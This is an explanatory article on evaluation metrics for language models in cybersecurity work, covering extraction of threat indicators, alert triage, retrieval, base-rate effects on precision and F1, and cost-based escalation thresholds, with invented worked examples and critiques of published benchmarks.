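# Choosing metrics to evaluate language models on threat-intelligence extraction, alert triage and indicator retrieval

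## Security tasks, reference answers and the standard metrics

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their tools and their methods. Security companies and government agencies publish most of it as written reports after investigating attacks. Many of its readers work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles alerts from monitoring software. There can easily be more reports and alerts than people have time to read, so security teams and researchers use large language models to extract facts from reports, judge alerts and find records in stores of threat data.

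To test how well a model does a security task, an evaluator gives it a set of cases, compares its outputs with answers from experts or databases, and summarizes the comparison as a score. The usual metrics are accuracy, precision, recall, F1, the top-k hit ratio and a text-similarity score such as BERTScore. A poor system can score highly on any of them because of how they are calculated.

### A report, an alert and a query

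Here is a threat report, invented and far shorter than a real one:

> In March the group Copper Heron emailed a false invoice to staff at three port operators. One copy came in through the victim's mail gateway at 192.0.2.8. Opening the attachment started a PowerShell script, which downloaded the Tidewrack malware from files[.]harbour-invoices[.]example. Infected machines then contacted 203.0.113.47 and 198.51.100.12 for instructions. The malware file has the SHA-256 hash 9f2c…e41b.

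Extraction means turning this prose into data. An analyst would first want the indicators of compromise (IoCs), the concrete traces by which other organisations can recognise the same attack. The report contains four: the download domain, the two addresses that infected machines contacted, and the file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Report writers put brackets in the domain so that nobody clicks the link by accident. The mail gateway's address belongs to a victim, so it is not an indicator, although it looks like one. The analyst would also want the name of the actor, Copper Heron, and the attack techniques.

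The common vocabulary for techniques is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviours that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The three entries that fit here are T1566.001 (a malicious email attachment), T1059.001 (PowerShell) and T1105 (bringing tools onto the victim's machine). *CTI2TTP* (2026) presents a system for extracting techniques and frames the task as multi-label prediction, in which the model has to find the complete set of techniques for each report.

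In classification, a model assigns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a monitoring tool reports that Microsoft Word started PowerShell with an encoded command at 02:14 on a laptop in the finance department. Someone may have opened Copper Heron's invoice, or an accountant's old macro may have run its nightly job. Alert triage is deciding whether to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Labelling a software vulnerability by its attack vector is also classification. The label records whether an attacker can exploit the vulnerability over the network, only from the machine itself, or only with physical access.

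In retrieval, the analyst types a query such as "indicators for Tidewrack", and the system returns a ranked list of records from a database.

### Counting right and wrong answers

All the scores below compare an output with a reference answer, the answer that the evaluator treats as correct. Papers also call it the gold answer or ground truth. The reference answer is a single label for the alert and a list for extraction.

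Suppose a triage system receives 100 alerts, 20 of which are attacks, and escalates 25 alerts, 15 of them correctly. The confusion matrix is a table that sorts the alerts into four boxes, by whether each was an attack and whether the system escalated it.

| | Really an attack | Really harmless |
|---|---|---|
| System escalates | 15 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) |
| System dismisses | 5 false negatives (FN) | 70 true negatives (TN) |

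Accuracy is the share of cases the system got right, (TP + TN) / all cases, here 85 / 100 = 0.85. A system that dismissed every alert would catch no attacks but still score 0.80, and its score would rise as attacks became rarer.

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are attacks, TP / (TP + FP), here 15 / 25 = 0.60. Recall, which some papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the system escalated, TP / (TP + FN), here 15 / 20 = 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the system wrongly flagged, FP / (FP + TN), here 10 / 80 = 0.125. Specificity is one minus this rate. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), which describes a model-based system for detecting and resolving threats, includes the false-positive rate in its evaluation because false alerts add to analysts' workload and tire them. A simpler measure of the same burden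 is the investigation load, the share of all alerts that reach an analyst, here 25 / 100 = 0.25.

F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the triage system it comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, which is its point. A system that escalated all 100 alerts would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20; their ordinary average is a respectable-looking 0.60, while F1 is 0.33. F-beta is the same idea with a dial. It weights recall beta times as heavily as precision:

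F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

With beta set to 2, the example system scores 0.71 instead of 0.67, because its recall is its better half.

In extraction, an indicator that the model copies incorrectly counts as both a false positive and a false negative. Suppose a model reads the Copper Heron report and returns five indicators: the download domain, 203.0.113.47, the file hash, 192.0.2.8 and 198.51.100.21. The first three are correct. The fourth is the victim's mail gateway, and the fifth is 198.51.100.12 with two digits swapped. The model therefore has three true positives, two false positives and one false negative. Precision is 3 / 5 = 0.60, recall is 3 / 4 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67.

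In extraction, the fourth box, true negatives, would hold all the strings in the report that the model rightly left alone, and there is no sensible way to count them. Accuracy and the false-positive rate therefore have no natural value for extraction. F1 can be calculated without true negatives, as this equivalent formula shows: F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). This is a good reason for F1's popularity in extraction work. Because precision, recall and F1 all ignore true negatives, the extraction model and the triage system have identical scores on all three, although one garbled an address and the other dismissed five attacks.

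### When does an answer count as a match?

The count of three correct indicators assumes that two spellings of the domain are the same, since the report writes it with brackets and a reference list would normally store it without them. The rule for deciding which spellings count as the same is called the matching rule, and it can change a score substantially.

If matching requires identical strings, the bracketed domain counts as wrong, only two indicators match, and F1 falls to 0.44. If matching accepts similar strings, 198.51.100.21 counts as a match for 198.51.100.12, so four of the model's five indicators match, recall is perfect, and F1 rises to 0.89. The model's output is the same in all three cases, but the loosest rule gives the best score because it accepts an address that appears nowhere in the report.

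Evaluators can disagree more about names and relations than about addresses. *Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026) discusses systems that extract statements of the form subject, relation, object, and gives the example of a model that returns "APT29, uses, Cobalt Strike" where the reference has "APT29, deployed, Cobalt Strike Beacon". (APT29 is a hacking group, and Cobalt Strike is an attack-simulation tool that real attackers also use.) The score depends on whether names must be identical or may overlap, and on whether "uses" and "deployed" are compatible relations. The evaluator also has to decide whether a statement still counts if its subject and object are reversed.

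Hakim and Song define a matching protocol as a test and a scope. The test decides whether a returned item equals a reference item. The scope determines whether items from one report may match only that report's reference list or any list in the collection. Their protocols match one to one, so each reference item can match only one returned item. Otherwise, a model could list the same address three times and get three true positives.

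Single-label tasks also need a rule for what counts as correct, though a simpler one. For its accuracy figures, *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which introduces a model for content and AI safety, counts a final answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference after normalisation of its format.

Precision also depends on what counts as one case. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) presents a benchmark in which models read the records of attack scenarios and harmless scenarios in chunks. In its classification task, a model earns one true positive for an attack scenario if it flags any chunk of it, but every chunk it flags in a harmless scenario is a separate false positive. If a model flags one chunk of an attack and three chunks of a harmless scenario, its precision is 1 / 4 = 0.25, whereas counting whole scenarios would give 1 / 2 = 0.50.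 This method has some practical logic, since one correct flag is enough to start an investigation and somebody has to check each false one. But precision on this benchmark means something different from precision counted per alert.

To score many reports, an evaluator can use a micro average, which pools all items and computes one score, or a macro average, which computes a score for each report or class and takes the mean. The final scores in *CTI2TTP* are macro averages over reports, while *Yuvion LLM* uses a macro average over classes so that a rare class weighs as much as a common one.

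### Scores for ranked lists and free text

The usual score for ranked lists is the top-k hit ratio, or hit@k, which is the fraction of queries with at least one relevant item among the first k results. If eight of ten queries return a relevant item in the first five results, hit@5 is 0.80. A query with a single relevant item in fifth place counts as much as one whose first five results are all relevant.

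Free text is harder to score, because two good summaries of the same attack may share few words. Older metrics still count word overlap. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes brevity. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how overlap can mislead. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

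BERTScore compares the meaning of an output with that of a reference text. A pretrained language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in both texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. The method then matches each output token to the most similar reference token, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. BERTScore precision is the average of these similarities. Recall is the average when each reference token is matched to its most similar output token, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

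These names come from the confusion matrix, but the procedure doesn't determine whether a statement is right or wrong. In principle the scores run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observed that in practice they fall in a narrower band. They therefore suggested rescaling each score to (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random pairs of unrelated sentences. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. The rescaling only makes the scores easier to read and doesn't change how systems rank.

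Some evaluators use an LLM judge instead of a formula. The judge is a second language model that reads the output and the reference and labels the output correct or incorrect.

### One metric per output type

Evaluators usually choose a metric by the form of the output, with F1 for lists, accuracy for labels, hit@k for rankings and a similarity score for prose. CyberTeam, a benchmark for "blue teams" (the defenders of an organisation's systems), follows this convention more fully than most. *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, and *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) revised it but kept the same assignment of metrics. The benchmark has 452,293 test cases from 23 sources, divided among 30 tasks.

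| Metric | Tasks | Test cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10 | 181,505 | Indicators, threat actors, malware names, attack techniques |
| BERTScore | 9 | 95,973 | Descriptions of network behaviour, timelines of an attack |
| Accuracy | 6 | 106,975 | Attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required |
| Hit@k | 3 | 44,992 | Response playbooks, patching tools, security advisories |
| Numeric distance | 1 | 11,507 | Severity score |
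| Code pass rate | 1 | 11,341 | Patch code |

The reasons for these choices are mostly sensible. Meng and colleagues justify F1 on the grounds that too many irrelevant indicators overwhelm the analyst and a missed one may leave an attacker unnoticed, so a score should reflect both. They consider accuracy suitable for labels because it is intuitive and shows how often predictions agree with established categories. They choose BERTScore for prose because technically equivalent descriptions can differ in wording, and because Zhang and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with human judgement. However, that finding came from machine translation and image captions, not security reports.

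Hit@k measures whether a system puts something relevant among its first k results, with k set to 10 by default, which matters when a team is short of time. In the paper's example, a query about a ransomware family, hit@5 checks for at least one valid indicator, such as a file hash, among the first five results. The severity score is one minus the gap between the predicted and true scores divided by the maximum of 10, so a prediction of 7.5 against a true 9.0 earns 0.85. Patch code has to pass software tests, and Meng and colleagues call the pass rate a coarse indicator. It is the only one of the six metrics that involves running the output to see whether it works.

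In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues justify BERTScore, hit@k, the distance and the pass rate in the appendix, but give F1 and accuracy only a sentence each in the main text. They defend F1 and accuracy more fully in the 2026 version. Both versions are inconsistent about privilege escalation inference (did the attacker gain higher access rights?). The main text gives it as an example of a classification task measured by accuracy, but the table of tasks lists it under BERTScore. The same question can be answered with "yes" or with a paragraph of explanation, so the evaluator chooses the "output type" that is supposed to determine the metric.

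CyberTeam scales all six metrics to the same range, but scores on different metrics are not directly comparable. With the benchmark's guided workflow, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 92.7 on recommending playbooks, 91.0 on adjusting security controls and 88.7 on writing patches. The first score is the percentage of queries with a relevant playbook in the top ten. The second is an average similarity between tokens, on a scale where unrelated text may score well above zero. The third is the percentage of tests that the code passed. These scores therefore can't be used to determine which of the three tasks GPT-5.1 does best.

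Other papers use metrics similar to CyberTeam's. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* scores detection with confusion-matrix metrics and generated database queries with BLEU and ROUGE-L. *RulePilot* (2025), which describes a system that writes detection rules, reports ROUGE, BLEU, a related overlap score, precision, recall and F1, and also uses an LLM judge.

### What the output type cannot settle

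The form of an answer does not show how much harm a mistake would do. F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. In the Copper Heron example, a team that fed the model's list into its firewall would block the victim's own mail gateway and leave 198.51.100.12 open to the attackers. Which error is worse depends on the organisation. In triage the difference is usually larger, because a false positive takes up some minutes of an analyst's time, while a false negative can lead to the loss of the company's network. Meng and colleagues name both kinds of harm when they argue for F1, but they give no reason for weighting them equally. F-beta allows the two errors to be weighted differently, but CyberTeam does not use it.

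The scores also don't show prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive. If nine in ten vulnerabilities in a test set had "network" as their attack vector, a program that always answered "network" would have an accuracy of 0.90. This problem is worst in triage. None of CyberTeam's 30 tasks requires a decision to dismiss or escalate, so its results are better evidence about extraction than about triage.

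Meng and colleagues state no matching rule for their ten F1 tasks. For hit@k, they print the instructions for an LLM judge, which tell it to report a hit "if at least one match exists" but don't define "match". Such gaps are common in this field. Hakim and Song read the evaluation sections of twelve other extraction systems and benchmarks and could reimplement the matching rule for only five. Three more named a general approach, such as semantic similarity, but not the model or threshold. They found no criterion for the remaining four. One person did the reading, in a single pass, and may have missed rules that exist only in released code. Even so, a reader comparing two published F1 scores will often be unable to tell whether they use the same matching rule.

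The last gap is factual correctness, mainly in prose answers. BERTScore and older metrics such as ROUGE measure how closely an answer resembles a reference, so they can miss factual errors. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a summary that scores highly on ROUGE but contains a wrong date or figure. In security writing, one such error can make a sentence useless, as when a digit in an address is swapped. CyberTeam uses BERTScore even for the task of identifying an attacker's working hours, where the answer is a schedule.

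CyberTeam's printed formula averages only over the tokens of the model's output, which is the precision component of BERTScore. By that formula, an output that repeated one sentence of a long reference and omitted everything else could still score close to the maximum.

*CyberRAG* (2025), on a tool that classifies web attacks and explains them in writing, reports BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore and adds a custom measure of factual consistency, which checks each explanation against the evidence that the system retrieved. This improves on measuring resemblance alone, but it depends on the quality of that evidence. In their failure analysis, Meng and colleagues found that retrieval sometimes returned documents with similar wording but the wrong content, which led to outdated or mismatched remediation advice. Such advice would pass a consistency check because it agrees with its sources.

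## Accuracy, precision, recall and F-scores when attacks are rare

The invented triage example in the last section had 20 attacks in 100 alerts, but real queues can hold far fewer. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million network alerts that a supercomputing centre in Illinois recorded between 2018 and 2022. They could connect only 0.01% of the alerts, or one in ten thousand, with a successful attack. When attacks are this rare, almost all the alarms from a detector with respectable error rates are false, and several of the standard scores do not show this.

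### Precision from recall, false-positive rate and prevalence

Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Of all alerts, a share p × r are attacks that the detector escalates, and a share (1 − p) × f are harmless alerts that it escalates by mistake. Precision is the attacks' part of that total:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Precision changes with the proportion of alerts that are attacks, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same because recall depends only on how the detector handles attacks and the false-positive rate only on how it handles harmless alerts. The example below shows a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on 100,000 alerts at four attack prevalences.

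| Prevalence | Attacks | Attacks escalated | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of dismissing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0.67 | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 0.15 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 0.02 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

At the 0.01% attack rate that Yang and colleagues measured, 100,000 alerts would include ten attacks. The same detector would find nine of them and raise 5,000 false alarms. Yang and colleagues' centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, so 100,000 alerts is roughly one day's work for a security team of nine people.

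Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, derived the formula for precision from Bayes' theorem and called precision the "Bayesian detection rate". He assumed a small network that writes a million audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. A detector that caught every one of these records would still need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a detector by its error rates while ignoring how rare intrusions are.

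People who know about the base-rate fallacy still fall into it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model built to spot attackers' misuse of tools that come with the operating system. The model produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected, and only later did they work out that the base rate was the cause. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. They found the fallacy in 10% of them and unsuitable performance measures, at least in part, in more than half. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 77% agreed that the fallacy is frequent in security research. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still have no clear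 idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

Authors seldom warn readers about such problems. Arp and colleagues found some discussion in the text for 22% of the pitfalls they identified. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which reviews 72 papers on language models in security against its own list of nine pitfalls, reports a share of 15.7%.

The value of p also depends on what the evaluator counts as positive. Yang and colleagues use "true attack" only for a successful compromise. At least 27% of their alerts came from real attackers who failed, so counting those as attacks too would make the prevalence thousands of times higher on the same log. Recall on a queue of alerts also leaves out attacks that never raised an alert. Of 11 successful attacks at the centre during those years, analysts could not have detected four from the network alerts, so a triage system with perfect recall on those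 alerts would still have missed them.

### Baselines that never read the alert

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity weighted by prevalence, p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − f), where p is the share of alerts that are attacks, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. As attacks become rarer, accuracy approaches specificity and depends less on recall. At 1% prevalence, a detector that finds nine attacks in ten and has a specificity of 0.95 has an accuracy of about 95%. A program that dismisses every alert scores higher, with an accuracy of 1 − p, or 99%.

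A detector is more accurate than a baseline that labels everything benign only if it produces more true positives than false positives, meaning its precision exceeds one half. Much useful security screening has precision well below that.

Even if a detector beats the baseline, its accuracy can barely change when it becomes much worse at finding attacks. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones, then repeated the experiment with malware from a different app store. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, so the share of malware missed more than quadrupled, but accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980.

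F1 has the opposite baseline. A program that escalates everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, which gives

F1 of always escalating = 2p / (1 + p)

Labeling every item an attack gives an F1 score of 0.02 when 1% of items are attacks, 0.18 at 10%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. On a test set made up mostly of attacks, a model with an F1 of 0.9 can therefore score lower than this baseline.

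Both baselines help in interpreting published results. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* tests its detection step on 20,000 log entries, 40% of them critical, a share the paper calls realistic. On that set, dismissing everything would give an accuracy of 0.60, and escalating everything would give an F1 of 0.571. All five classical machine-learning models in the comparison fall below that F1. Qwen3, one of the six language models, has an F1 of 0.610, slightly above the baseline, but its accuracy of 0.514 is well below the 0.60 from dismissing everything. It flags 78% of the harmless entries.

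The weighted-mean formula can also reveal an error in reported results. The paper's proposed system, in which three language models vote, has a recall of 0.708 and a false-positive rate of 0.120. At 40% prevalence, those rates imply an accuracy of 0.81, but the paper reports 0.828. The reported precision of 0.795 is consistent with those rates at 40% prevalence. With the same rates, precision would be about 0.06 if 1% of the entries were critical.

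### What F1 leaves out, and why it doesn't travel

F1 has no term for true negatives. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, hold a detector at 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, and raise the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stays at 0.900, although the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged falls from all of them to about one in a thousand. F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. In another of their examples, the same results give an F1 of 0.727 with the rare class as positive and 0.984 with the common one, so an F1 for "correct triage" is ambiguous if the paper doesn't name the positive class.

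F1 can also mislead because it weights misses and false alarms equally. Suppose two systems each face 100 attacks. System A catches 80 and raises 20 false alarms, while system B catches 96 and raises 44. Both have an F1 of 0.80. If a missed attack is as bad as ten false alarms, A's errors are equivalent to 220 false alarms and B's to 84.

F1 scores from different test sets are not comparable unless the prevalence is the same. Writing F1 in terms of the error rates makes the dependence visible:

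F1 = 2r / (r + 1 + f × (1 − p) / p)

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) uses an equivalent form. The last term is the number of false alarms per attack, which rises sharply as p shrinks. The detector in the table above has an F1 of 0.77 at 10% prevalence. A worse detector, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, has an F1 of 0.80 on a test set that is half attacks. On the 10% set, its F1 falls to 0.44. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows the same reversal on constructed data, where a hard dataset has a higher F1 than an easy one when their shares of anomalies differ.

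The F1 ranking of two systems can reverse when prevalence changes, even if their error rates stay the same. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that researchers could exploit this by choosing a prevalence at which their own method wins, but it can also happen unintentionally. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, GPT-4o-mini working alone (recall 0.792, false-positive rate 0.153) has a higher F1 than the voting system, 0.782 against 0.749. At 1% prevalence with the same error rates, the voting system has the higher F1, 0.104 against 0.094. The two scores are equal at a prevalence of about 14%.

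The fix is to recompute F1 at one agreed prevalence, using the formula above with the chosen p. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the behaviour of language models, calls the result "calibrated F1". A reader who has only a paper's precision, recall and prevalence can first recover the false-positive rate, which is p × r × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − p)), where p is the paper's own prevalence. Precision and recall alone are not enough to recompute F1 at another prevalence.

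### F-beta, balanced accuracy, Matthews correlation and negative predictive value

F-beta looks like the obvious answer to unequal costs. In counts, it is

F-beta = (1 + beta²) × TP / ((1 + beta²) × TP + beta² × FN + FP)

so each miss weighs beta² times as much as a false alarm: four times for F2, nine times for F3. It helps when an evaluator knows that misses are worse and wants the ranking to reflect it. But the always-escalate program makes no misses, so its score rises with beta, to (1 + beta²) × p / (1 + beta² × p). On a test set with 40% positives it earns 0.57 under F1, 0.77 under F2 and 0.87 under F3. Under F2 the voting system in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* would score 0.72, worse than escalating everything, and Qwen3 with its 78% false-positive rate would score 0.78. F-beta inherits F1's dependence on prevalence too.

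Three other scores use true negatives. This table follows the first detector (90% recall, 5% false positives) through them.

| Prevalence | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation | Negative predictive value | The last score, for dismissing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.905 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.925 | 0.75 | 0.988 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.925 | 0.36 | 0.9989 | 0.990 |
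| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.925 | 0.12 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity. Dismissing every alert scores 0.5, and so does escalating every alert. Prevalence doesn't affect the metric, so it is good for comparing detectors across test sets. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it as the one metric for choosing an LLM judge, since a judge used to estimate how common something is has to do well on both classes. For triage, this stability is a problem because it hides the drop in precision when attacks are rare. The detector still scores 0.925 at 0.1% prevalence, where 98% of its escalations are false. Choosing by balanced accuracy also treats a miss as (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is prevalence. At 1% prevalence, that is 99 times as bad. That ratio may be right for a given team, but few people who report the metric have chosen it deliberately.

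The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the system's decisions:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance, and stays the same when the evaluator swaps the positive and negative classes. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, MCC rises from −0.100 to 0.899 as true negatives increase from 0 to 10,000, while F1 does not change. MCC is undefined for a program that dismisses or escalates everything, because the denominator is then zero, so such a program cannot get a misleadingly high score.

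Arp and colleagues advise using MCC where sampling has inflated the share of attacks in a test set, but MCC seems to help less than this advice suggests. Like F1, it changes with prevalence, though less steeply. This detector would have an MCC of 0.85 on a test set that is half attacks, compared with 0.36 on a queue that is 1% attacks. In their own malware experiment, the two metrics fell by nearly the same amount, F1 from 0.970 to 0.886 and MCC from 0.963 to 0.876.

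Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless, TN / (TN + FN). *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) includes it in a triage benchmark as a measure of how far a team can trust the system's closures. This matters because often nobody looks at a closed alert again. But as Axelsson noted, when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate. At 1% prevalence, a program that dismisses everything has an NPV of 0.990, so the detector's 0.9989 should be reported beside that baseline. The counts are easier to judge, with 100 attacks among 94,150 dismissed alerts.

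### Pricing a miss and a false alarm

All these scores fix the relative weight of the two errors somewhere in their formulas. A team can instead state it. Let Cf be the cost of a false alarm, Cm the cost of a miss, and q the probability that the alert on the screen is an attack. Escalating costs (1 − q) × Cf on average and dismissing costs q × Cm. Escalating is cheaper when q × Cm is greater than (1 − q) × Cf, which rearranges to

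escalate if q > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, an alert should go to an analyst when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 0.09. This includes an alert that is 85% likely to be harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule, which allows correct decisions to have costs too, and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Its example is a standard credit dataset that charges a bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The same mistake is easy to make in triage, because investigating an alert takes analysts' time whether or not it turns out to be an attack. If an investigation costs c and an undetected attack costs D, then Cf is c, Cm is D − c, and the threshold simplifies to c / D.

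Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the ten-to-one rule on a public network-traffic dataset, treating each connection as an alert. With a random-forest classifier and the usual 0.5 threshold, the simulated analyst missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. With adjusted probabilities and a 0.09 threshold, misses fell to 77 and false alarms rose to 18,007. The weighted error total, which counts each miss as ten false alarms, fell from 286,034 to 18,777. The drop is large, but the experiment scores the policy on the same total it was designed to minimise, and the table has no row for escalating everything, which would add one to the total for each harmless connection.

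Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 can lead to high costs when a miss costs much more than a false alarm. Baygin and colleagues simulated 2,000 test cases, a tenth of them positive, with a miss costing 20 times as much as a false alarm. Of the five thresholds they compared, the one chosen to maximize F1 had the highest F1 on the test cases, 0.738, but also the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to keep recall at 95% or more had an F1 of 0.515 and a cost of 274.0.

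The rule requires q to be a real probability, so a model's stated confidence can serve as q only if it is well calibrated. The probability also depends on prevalence. Elkan proved how to adjust a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that attacks and harmless cases each look the same as before. The adjustment multiplies the classifier's odds by the odds of an attack at the new base rate and divides by those at the old one. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts gives an alert a probability of 0.90. In a queue with 1% attacks, the corrected probability is 0.083, so the team should dismiss the alert under the ten-to-one rule.

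Constant costs are a simplification. The *Living-off-the-Land* paper argues that analysts should sift through extra false positives rather than risk missing real attacks, which is the usual view among defenders. Axelsson worried that operators would stop believing the alarm. He estimated that people would tolerate at most about 50% false alarms, and thought even that was generous, but his evidence came from studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in intrusion detection. If he is right, each extra false alarm also lowers the chance that an analyst acts on a real one, and Cf grows with the number of false alarms.

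### A prompted model gives one point

A conventional classifier gives each alert a score, so the evaluator can vary the threshold from 0 to 1 and record the error rates at each step. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate gives a ROC curve, and plotting precision against recall gives a precision-recall curve. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless alert. Arp and colleagues plot both curves for one set of scores with one attack per 100 harmless cases. The ROC curve looks excellent, with 99% of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate. But the precision-recall curve shows that precision at that point is only about 50%, because there are 100 false alarms for every 99 hits.

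A language model that answers only "escalate" or "dismiss" has no threshold to vary, so it has a single operating point, with one recall and one false-positive rate, and an AUC can't be computed. Tsegai and colleagues therefore plot each of their five prompting methods as one point on a precision-recall chart. A security team using such a model can't adjust a threshold to suit its own trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. It can reword the prompt, which shifts the operating point unpredictably, ask the model for a probability, or run the model several times and choose how many votes trigger an escalation. Three runs give three possible operating points (any vote, a majority, or all three) at three times the price.

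### Labels with more than two classes

With several classes, the most common label corresponds to "harmless" in triage. A program that always returns it has an accuracy equal to that label's share of the examples, s. Its F1 is 2s / (1 + s) on that class and zero on the others, so its macro F1 over K classes is 2s / ((1 + s) × K).

Yang and colleagues report that, in one such labelling, about 49% of alerts were benign triggers, meaning that the rule fired correctly on something the organisation had a legitimate reason to do. Failed attacks made up at least 27%, and true attacks 0.01%. A program that answered "benign trigger" every time would never find an attack, but it would have an accuracy of 0.49 and, with false positives as the fourth category, a macro F1 of 0.16.

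The same applies to the attack-vector label, one field of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The baseline accuracy is the share of the test set that has the most common value. Baygin and colleagues give a three-class example with 800, 150 and 50 cases. If these classes were "network", "local" and "physical", always answering "network" would score an accuracy of 0.80 and a macro F1 of 0.30. Their classifier's accuracy is only a little higher, at 0.890, but its macro F1 is much higher, at 0.707. Its F1 on the rarest class is 0.444.

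An average labelled macro may actually be weighted by class size. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* also reports results for predicting which of seven closure codes an analyst will give a ticket, and describes its averages as macro. In all 13 rows of its results, recall equals accuracy to three decimals. Recall weighted by class size always equals accuracy, but macro recall would be unlikely to match it in every row unless the seven codes were equally common. The system's 0.857 F1 is therefore probably weighted too, and is little evidence of performance on the rare codes, which include successful attacks.

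### One number or two

A single score makes it easier to rank systems. A developer comparing 40 prompts has to pick one, and a pair of numbers often leaves no winner because one prompt has better recall and another has fewer false alarms. Security researchers have tried to build a single score that accounts for how rare attacks are. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes "intrusion detection capability", which measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion the alarm removes. For the 90%/5% detector, it is 0.62 at 50% prevalence and 0.41 at 1%. It is a sounder measure than F1, but it is hard to explain to a manager deciding how many analysts to schedule.

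Critics reply that any single score builds in a trade-off the reader did not choose. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes the objection that a summary over all cost ratios is "worthless" when the real ratio falls to one side of the point where two classifiers cross. It describes ROC plots, which show both error rates, as a long-known alternative. It also introduces cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost against a combination of prevalence and the cost ratio. Arp and colleagues likewise consider one value insufficient for evaluating a detection system.

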